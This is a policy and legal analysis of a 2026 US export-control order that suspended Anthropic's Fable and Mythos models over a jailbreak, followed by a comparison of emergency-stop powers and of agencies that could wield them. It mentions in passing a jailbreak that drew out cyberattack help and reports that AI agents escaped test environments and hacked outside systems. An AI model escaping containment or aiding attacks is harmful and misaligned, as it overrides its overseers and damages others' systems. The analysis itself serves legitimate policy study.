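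Semafor, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. The regulation that Commerce invoked concerns foreign military intelligence services, so this suspicion would fit it much better than a jailbreak of Fable does.

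Amazon has not explained its part. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

### The legal theory, step by step

Commerce could use export law against the models only if that law covered them. The Export Administration Regulations apply to commodities, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce had never before applied the "technology" category to a model as such, as distinct from the weights or code behind it. Lutnick did not identify the other items that Fable or Mythos was needed to make or use. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list,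 but the Trump administration had abandoned it in May 2025, so the list had no ready category for either model.

To impose a licence requirement at once, Commerce cited section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send an "is informed" letter. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia, Venezuela or one of several other listed countries. The definition of that end use is narrow, covering activities such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items to support an intelligence or reconnaissance unit of a country's armed services.

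It is hard to justify a ban on every foreign person in the world on that basis. Such a ban covers a Canadian programmer fixing a website as well as a Chinese military intelligence officer. The government's best reply is probably that a hostile intelligence service could use an account in a friendly country, so any foreign access carries some risk of diversion. But the same could be said of most exports, and if that risk were enough, the regulation's list of countries would have little purpose. The *Harvard Law Review* essay on the order adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

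Commerce also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This provision, which has no list of countries, requires the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls. But it applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", in the wording reproduced by FindLaw, and that identification process must include a period for public notice and comment. Commerce held no such period for Fable or Mythos in the three days between their launch and the letter. The government could argue that interim controls are meant for urgent cases, but the text seems to let it speed up only the controls, not the identification process.

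Neither authority clearly supports the whole order. Section 744.22 allows a private letter without public comment, but it is tied to certain countries' military intelligence. Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but it appears to require a process that Commerce skipped.

Finally, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. For users abroad, it had to treat access to the model as sending the model out of the country. For foreign nationals in the United States, it relied on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to the foreign person. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in an oral or written exchange.

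Fable users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. BIS's traditional view that using software online is not an export rests on advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which, as Mayer Brown notes, are still on the BIS website. A cloud provider did not have to police what users did on its servers, as DeButts (2014) told clients, but it was still responsible for what it actually knew. Companies had relied on this guidance for years, which may be one reason Anthropic had no system for checking nationality when it needed one.

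Each way to rescue the theory has a drawback. The government could apply it only to the model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export law. But that would affect only the foreign employees who handle the weights, some of whom Anthropic might need to fix the jailbreak, and every customer would keep access. The government could instead treat the models' answers as technology, because instructions for a cyberattack may be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but most answers have nothing to do with hacking. A ban on all of them therefore makes sense only as a precaution against failing safeguards, and the two sides disputed whether the safeguards were failing.

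The remaining possibility is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that, according to BIS, merely potential access to technology is not a release. It also notes that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd for the rule to cover a chatbot's answers because someone might, with great effort, reconstruct part of the model from them.

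Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He was judging export law as a possible basis for such an order, and the provisions Lutnick cited are a weaker basis than he might have expected. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter, calls the backing "novel and uncertain" and says it is "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. The doubters seem to have the stronger case about ordinary users. Commerce had a much stronger case about foreign employees with access to the weights, but an order confined to them would not have shut anything down.

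### The effect on customers, and Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and earlier that month it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Security teams complained first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that its action had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, argued that the order shortened the already brief time companies had to find their own weaknesses before attackers made full use of such models. She also warned that a nationality rule would split security teams that depend on foreign engineers.

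These are informed predictions, and nobody appears to have traced a particular breach or late repair to the suspension. If Anthropic's older models could do everything in the Amazon report, as its own tests indicated, the government had little reason to fear that report, but defenders could also continue much of their routine work on those models. They lost the ability to use Mythos on the hard problems.

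One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The start-up, which builds litigation software, claimed a contractual right to use Fable and called the model integral to its platform, as MLex reports in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also employs developers in Canada, so the ban would have affected it even if applied only to the users it targeted. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, that no export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from the president's sanctions powers.

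Legion's complaint says that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion needed to make this claim because a plaintiff must trace its loss to the defendant, in this case the government. The government could answer that its letter left Americans free to use Fable and that Anthropic chose to turn them away. Lutnick's reported remark that a shutdown was the goal would be Legion's best evidence against that defence.

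The court does not appear to have decided whether the order was lawful. Commerce withdrew the letter a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to vacate or enjoin. Courts sometimes hear a challenge to an action that has ended if it was too brief to litigate and is likely to recur, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a customer whose access has been restored has less reason to keep litigating. Anthropic was the more obvious plaintiff, but it negotiated instead of suing. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

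### How the models came back, and at what price

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. According to a US official, the company wanted to prove that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. The Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also took part. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. It says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate for the old safeguards, the government's own testers thought well of the protections whose supposed failure had led to the order.

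Commerce first eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access. Clearing whole organisations removed the need to sort individual users by nationality, which was why the models had gone offline for everyone. Commerce could have tried this on 12 June, at least for Mythos, whose users Anthropic had already vetted.

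On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Some of Mythos's international partners were still waiting for approval. The new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to an older model, which makes Fable slightly worse for its users than before.

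Lutnick based the withdrawal partly on promises. Baran reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Anthropic's own list is more detailed:

- Government partners will get early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand while they test.
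- Anthropic will notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and will show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

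Anthropic says some of this continues work it was already doing, and much of it is probably worthwhile. But computing for government research has little to do with whether Fable would write exploit code. A company whose main product is offline cannot bargain hard, and an official who can keep that product offline indefinitely can ask for more than a fix to the model. A statute could prevent this by requiring the government to lift an order once the company fixes the danger named in it.

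### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The four were Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked what the factual basis was for finding a military-intelligence risk, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. It also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what the company would have to do to get the order lifted, and who in the administration would decide. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

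Kessler testified in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an "is informed" letter. He may well be right about section 744.22. His position looks weaker under section 4817, because the four House members had asked specifically whether Commerce had followed the interagency process they understood that section to require.

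Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to developers who do not follow the officially voluntary process in the June executive order.

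### What the order lacked

Lutnick's letter named the laws he was relying on but gave no reasons. The public learned its wording only because Bloomberg obtained a copy, and the government has still not published the evaluation that Kessler said the letter was based on. Some secrecy is reasonable when an explanation might teach others the jailbreak, but officials could have told customers what kind of danger they feared, or at least given Anthropic the evidence in writing.

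There was no standard either. The closest thing was an unnamed official's remark to Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Other developers could not tell from this what that level was or how the government would measure it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, which would at least apply to every developer. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A government could sensibly use the same criteria, but it should not leave the scoring to the company whose model is at issue.

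Amodei and his colleagues argued Anthropic's case to officials on the day of the order. But those officials had already demanded a shutdown, Anthropic had received the evidence only verbally, and no independent person could rule on the dispute. Customers had no say. Anthropic objected largely to the procedure, since its first statement had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

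The order's lack of an end date may have done the most damage. The restriction applied until further notice, and the formal way out was to apply for licences, which the regulation requires BIS to review under a presumption of denial. Officials never had to justify keeping the restriction in place. If the order had expired after a few days unless Commerce renewed it with written findings, the government would have had to set out its test results while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington to respond.

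## Learning from emergency-stop powers in other fields and countries

Governments have built or proposed emergency stops for mobile networks, internet traffic, aircraft and AI models. Five examples bear on what the June order lacked: a standard, written evidence and an end date. The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest evidence because it is the only compulsory stop of the five with a well-documented public history. DHS keeps most of its protocol for mobile networks secret, and the European Commission has had its power over AI models for only four months. A US bill on emergency stops for internet traffic failed in 2010, and British ministers have rejected a proposed power over AI in data centres.

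### Standard Operating Procedure 303

DHS already has a procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), for getting mobile phone networks shut down and restored, in a single tunnel or across a whole metropolitan area. One purpose is to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone.

Authorities in New York reacted to the London bombings of 7 July 2005 by cutting mobile service in four road tunnels into Manhattan without warning the phone companies or the public. A committee of telecommunications executives that advises the president found that this had caused disorder for both officials and companies. In response, the National Communications System, then part of DHS, approved a common shutdown procedure in March 2006. The public learned of it only when the committee mentioned it, without details, in its review for 2006–2007, according to the complaint reproduced in EPIC's *Joint Appendix*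 (2014). The review called it a "shutdown and restoration process" for wireless networks in national crises, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*.

A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or DHS's operations centre can start a shutdown by contacting the National Coordinating Center, where government staff and phone companies handle communications emergencies together. Staff there confirm who is calling, ask a series of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notify the carriers in the area. Restoring service follows a similar route. The centre is now part of CISA, the agency that would carry out H.R. 9917. CISA therefore has a procedure for relaying shutdown requests, but no comparable procedure for judging an AI model.

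Midpage (2015), a legal research site, summarises SOP 303 as a protocol for voluntary shutdowns. It therefore does not itself compel carriers to obey, so it is not strictly an emergency-stop power. Carriers have good reason to cooperate when the danger is a bomb and the interruption is short, but an AI developer may be less willing to withdraw its main product for an unknown period.

In August 2011, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco region's rail agency, cut mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest over a killing by one of its police officers. BART controlled the equipment and acted on its own, not under SOP 303. But passengers could not call for help, and the case showed that officials might use a safety measure against people they found inconvenient. California responded in 2013 with a law requiring a judge's order before officials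 interrupt communications. In an extreme emergency, officials may act first but must apply to a court within six hours.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked DHS for the text of SOP 303 in July 2012 and sued in February 2013. DHS released a heavily redacted copy, arguing that anyone who knew the verification steps could impersonate an official or bypass the checks, and so help a bomber. A district judge ruled for EPIC later that year, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision in February 2015.

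The case depended on Exemption 7(F) of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual". According to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the court found that preventing crime and keeping people safe were law enforcement purposes, and held that DHS did not have to identify the people at risk. The ruling let DHS withhold much if not all of the protocol, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), though the court sent the case back for further consideration. EPIC asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that no earlier court had read the exemption so broadly, but the justices declined in January 2016.

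DHS's fear of impostors is reasonable, and it applies to AI too, because a convincing forged shutdown order could cut off hundreds of millions of users. But that fear is a much stronger reason to hide passwords, contact numbers and test questions than to hide the circumstances in which officials may switch off a city's phones. A law on AI shutdowns can state in the statute when officials may order one and keep only the verification steps confidential.

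### The 2010 "internet kill switch" bill

Congress has considered giving DHS emergency authority over private computer systems before. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480, the *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010*, which would have created a National Center for Cybersecurity and Communications inside DHS.

Under the emergency power, the President would first declare a national cyber emergency if an attack on critical infrastructure was under way or imminent, and would notify Congress and the owners of the systems at risk. The head of the new DHS centre would then order those owners to take emergency measures, choosing the least disruptive means feasible. The measures would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed them. Under the committee's amended bill, renewals could not run past 120 days without approval from Congress.

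Opponents called this an internet kill switch. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worried that the power would include "authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", as CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported. The suspicion had some basis, because an earlier bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, S. 773, would have let the government order certain networks disconnected. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011) reports that the sponsors later removed that power because it was unpopular and added a statement that the bill did not expand the president's existing authority.

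Senators Lieberman and Collins published a rebuttal, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), the day before their committee considered S. 3480. It argued mainly that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the president a blunter power over networks, and that a president would be less likely to use that power if a narrower one were available. The argument was sensible, but S. 3480 would have left section 706 in place, so a president could still have used the blunter power.

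The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 24 June, according to its *Senators Lieberman, Collins, Carper Highlight Privacy, Civil Liberties Protections in Cybersecurity Legislation*. Lieberman did not formally report it to the Senate until 15 December, days before the session ended, and it lapsed without a floor vote. The sponsors introduced a new version in February 2011, weeks after Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet. This version expressly denied the president any authority to shut the internet down, but it did not advance.

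The "kill switch" label clearly hurt the earlier bill, but it was probably not the only reason the bill failed. In 2012 Lieberman and Collins introduced a cybersecurity bill without the emergency power, and it still failed in the Senate, where business groups opposed its security standards. An emergency power may therefore be easier to pass in a bill that does not also impose many everyday duties. The sponsors of H.R. 9917 have put the same label in their bill's title, which suggests that they expect the public to fear AI more than the government's power to shut it down.

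### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order without notice when an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The agency must then promptly begin a proceeding on the matter. In March 2019, the FAA used its emergency powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its decades in service. The agency evidently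 thought its instructions would keep the risk acceptable for the months a fix would take.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next morning, citing two similar accidents soon after take-off in nearly new aircraft. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and others followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Boeing's chief executive had called President Trump that day to vouch for the plane.

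The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on the afternoon of 13 March, almost three days after China and a few hours after Canada. Elwell signed the order, but Trump announced it first. The agency relied on refined satellite tracking data, which showed that the Ethiopian plane had behaved much like the Lion Air one, and on physical evidence from the wreckage. Boeing said it still had full confidence in the aircraft but recommended grounding the worldwide fleet.

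American officials had wanted data that connected the crashes, while other regulators acted on the pattern alone. The FAA's approach was defensible in principle, since a regulator that grounds planes on suspicion will sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken grounding would have done far less harm than a mistaken delay. American airlines had about 70 of these aircraft and could put many passengers on other planes, whereas a third crash might have killed everyone on board. No American MAX crashed during the delay, which was luck as much as judgement. The four months between the crashes mattered much more than this delay. By the end of 2018 the FAA knew about the defect, had an estimate of its consequences and had the legal power to act, so a stronger statute would not have helped.

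This suggests that ordering a short pause of an AI system should require less proof than ordering a long one. It also gives reason to doubt that a specialist regulator's expertise will make it act promptly. The FAA had far more experience with aircraft than any agency has with frontier models, and it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

The order had no expiry date and applied until the FAA rescinded or changed it. The agency published its proposed repairs for public comment, then lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Its new head, Steve Dickson, had flown the modified plane himself. Airlines then had to install software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, separate certain wiring, and test-fly each aircraft, and pilots needed new training. Europe did not make its own decision until January 2021.

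Boeing waited far longer than Anthropic did in June 2026, but the conditions it had to meet were public and concerned the safety of the plane. The FAA's order also covered only American airlines and American airspace, so other countries could judge the evidence for themselves. Foreign governments don't have that choice when an American developer switches off a model at its source.

### The European Commission's power over AI models

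The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling its use. Although the Act calls this measure a request, a company that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

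The Commission usually proceeds in steps. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a concrete risk at EU level. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company and can make any commitments offered there legally binding. It must give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

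Europe's binding commitments are a useful alternative to the bargaining that ended the June order. Both rely on promises from a company under pressure, but the European process produces a formal decision and requires the commitments to address the systemic risk.

The conditions for using these powers are less impressive. The Commission may ask a company to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would also hold the Commission to EU law's general requirement of proportionality, but it is still odd to set a stricter test for mitigation than for a recall.

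The power also applies only within the European market. A provider could satisfy an order to withdraw a model by blocking customers in Europe, while the same model continued to run agents from servers in Virginia. American export controls have the opposite weakness, since they reach foreign users but not domestic ones. Neither power would reliably stop an agent that had already escaped.

An early test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

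Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. An accidental escape fits neither category well, because the developer meant to run a contained test but the agent acted on real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. The Commission's better argument is probably that the exclusion covers work inside the laboratory but not its effects outside. H.R. 9917 has its own exclusion for testing, so American drafters should watch how this dispute is resolved.

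The Commission could end either case with a fine, binding commitments or no action, and both incidents are already over, so the investigations do not mean that a shutdown is near.

### The British amendment on data centres

In the United Kingdom, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in one. The amendment had eleven other sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents.

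To use the power, the minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of a relevant computer network, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. This demanding test would not have supported the June order against Anthropic, because the jailbreak of Fable had not compromised any such network. The Hugging Face breach might well have failed the test too, since an attack on one company's platform is not necessarily catastrophic.

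The amendment covers preparation better than most such proposals. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The secure channel would meet much the same need as the verification step in SOP 303. After a shutdown, an operator could not restart until it had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each house.

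MPs debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Sobel argued that the government can regulate data centres if they are on British soil, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that week's withdrawal of Fable from foreign users as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American technology. An American shutdown power can therefore look like a threat to allies who rely on the same models.

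The Commons left the proposal out of the bill, but Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron revived it in the House of Lords. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Their version, printed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), extended the duties from data centre operators to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and added penalties of up to two years in prison.

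Sobel's text required written notice, reasons and a right to apply to the High Court whenever officials used their powers to close premises or turn systems off. The peers inserted a new subsection on penalties but did not update the cross-references, so their text, read literally, attaches the notice and the court application to the wrong subsections. A judge would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but nobody should have to argue about numbering during an emergency.

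More seriously, both versions give a clearer remedy to a company suspected of an offence than to one that obeys the minister's original direction. The right to notice and High Court relief arises when officials step in because they suspect that an operator has broken the rules. A company that obeys has no equivalent right under the clause and would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The clause also would not have created the power by itself, since it only allowed ministers to make regulations conferring it.

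In September the British government rejected the idea. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or others developed it elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The argument is reasonable for a country whose people mostly use American models. It is much weaker in the United States, where the leading developers have their headquarters and staff. Even in Britain, switching off a local data centre could stop an attack running from it.

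On 19 October ministers instead proposed an amendment to seek information that would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give officials very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. By 24 November MPs were voting on the Lords' changes to the bill, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). The shutdown clause does not appear to have been among those changes.

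### Which safeguards carry over

| Power | Trigger | Decision-maker | Secrecy | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOP 303 | A critical emergency, such as a bomb that a phone could set off | State advisers or DHS, after checks by the coordinating centre | Most of the text is secret | No published process | No known time limit |
| 2010 internet bill | An actual or imminent attack on critical infrastructure | The President declares the emergency, and DHS orders the measures | Notice to owners and Congress | Mainly by Congress | 30 days, renewable, with Congress's approval needed after 120 |
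| 737 MAX grounding | An air safety emergency | The head of the FAA | The order and its reasons were public | Federal appeals court | None; the FAA lifted the order after repairs |
| EU AI Act | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | The company receives reasons | Hearing, before or after; EU courts | No fixed limit |
| UK amendment | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Report to Parliament within seven days | High Court for enforcement action; parliamentary debate | No fixed limit; restart after fixes |

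Only the 2010 bill had an automatic end date. The others may lack one for good reason, since a defect does not disappear after 30 days and an expiry date could have let unrepaired planes fly again. An AI law could apply the 2010 bill's time limit to a first order issued on incomplete evidence, and require published repair conditions, like the FAA's, for any longer order.

Reporting to legislators is a weaker safeguard if ministers control the exceptions. The British bill separately lets ministers give companies national security directions. A minister agreed in committee that some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions. An opposition member later complained that a follow-up letter said copies would go to Parliament by default but allowed exceptions where national security made this impossible (TheyWorkForYou, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information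 Systems) Bill*, 2026). An American statute could require officials to send the full order to a named congressional committee even when they withhold it from the public.

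## Choosing the agency that gives the order

Two bills before the House would each create an emergency-stop power over frontier models. H.R. 9917 would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act, better known for its audits and incident reports, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. A bill could instead give the power to the Energy Department, an intelligence agency, the President, an independent commission or a court.

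The agency that gives the order needs enough technical knowledge to distinguish a real loss of control from a misleading report, and staff on duty at all hours to receive reports. It needs access to intelligence because a runaway AI agent and a foreign operation can look alike at first. It also needs lawyers who have written orders to companies and defended those orders. It needs some independence from the AI companies, which will argue against a shutdown, and from the White House, which may have its own quarrel with the company involved. The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate.

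| Candidate | Knowledge of frontier models | Round-the-clock staff | Intelligence | Experience of orders to companies | Distance from AI companies | Distance from the White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS through CISA | Low | High | Medium | Medium in DHS, low in CISA | Medium | Low |
| Commerce through BIS | Low | Unclear | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Commerce through CAISI | High | Low | Medium | None | Low | Low |
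| Energy Department | Medium | High for nuclear emergencies | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| NSA | High on hacking | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| President | None of his own | High | High | Through others | Varies | None |
| Independent commission | Congress must build it | Congress must build it | Low at first | Low at first | Depends on its rules | Low since June 2026 |
| Court | Low | Duty judges | Only what the agency submits | High | High | High |

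### Homeland Security and CISA

H.R. 9917 would add a section to title XXII of the Homeland Security Act, the part of the law that governs CISA. The choice makes sense if the main danger is damage to critical infrastructure. CISA warns the operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals about attacks, scans their networks for weaknesses and helps them recover. In 2022 Congress also told it to collect reports of serious cyber incidents from these operators. If a runaway agent broke into a water utility, CISA might hear of it from the utility before the developer noticed. CISA could also warn hospitals that depend on a model the government was about to shut down.

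CISA has much less experience giving orders to private companies. Michael LoSapio, President Trump's nominee to run it, called the agency "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also told senators that its "sole purpose" was to give resources and information to defenders (Geller 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). If CISA could also order companies to shut down their AI systems, some might hesitate to ask it for help.

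CISA once had something close to a shutdown power. Under a programme for high-risk chemical plants, DHS could order a plant to reduce or stop operations when a threat was imminent, but Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), also part of DHS, still issues binding security directives to airlines, railways and pipelines. DHS therefore has lawyers who know this work, as well as its protocol for mobile networks, but H.R. 9917 routes the power through CISA, which now has less practice in using such powers than the TSA.

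The administration has also removed nearly a third of CISA's workforce since January 2025, and most of those who left were senior career officials, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The last total CISA provided was 2,389 people in January 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and the number fell further during a DHS funding shutdown.

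Plans for CISA conflict. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut as much as $707 million and 766 full-time jobs, although the acting director has told staff that the agency will hire. The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) pointed to the same contradiction in an August letter to Congress's auditors and put the proposed loss at nearly 900 positions. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin named a target of about 2,800 employees. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026) presents this as a reduction, but it also puts the current workforce at about 2,200, so reaching the target would mean hiring some 600 people.

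Disputes unrelated to AI can hold up CISA's funding. DHS had no full-year appropriation for fiscal 2026 because Congress was fighting over immigration enforcement. Emergency staff generally keep working when funding lapses, but an agency can't easily recruit AI specialists when it can't promise to pay them on time.

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February, and an earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew later this year. In November, Trump nominated LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Senators Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North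 Carolina Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, which would slow a floor vote. If the Senate does not confirm LoSapio in December, a Democratic majority will decide what happens next.

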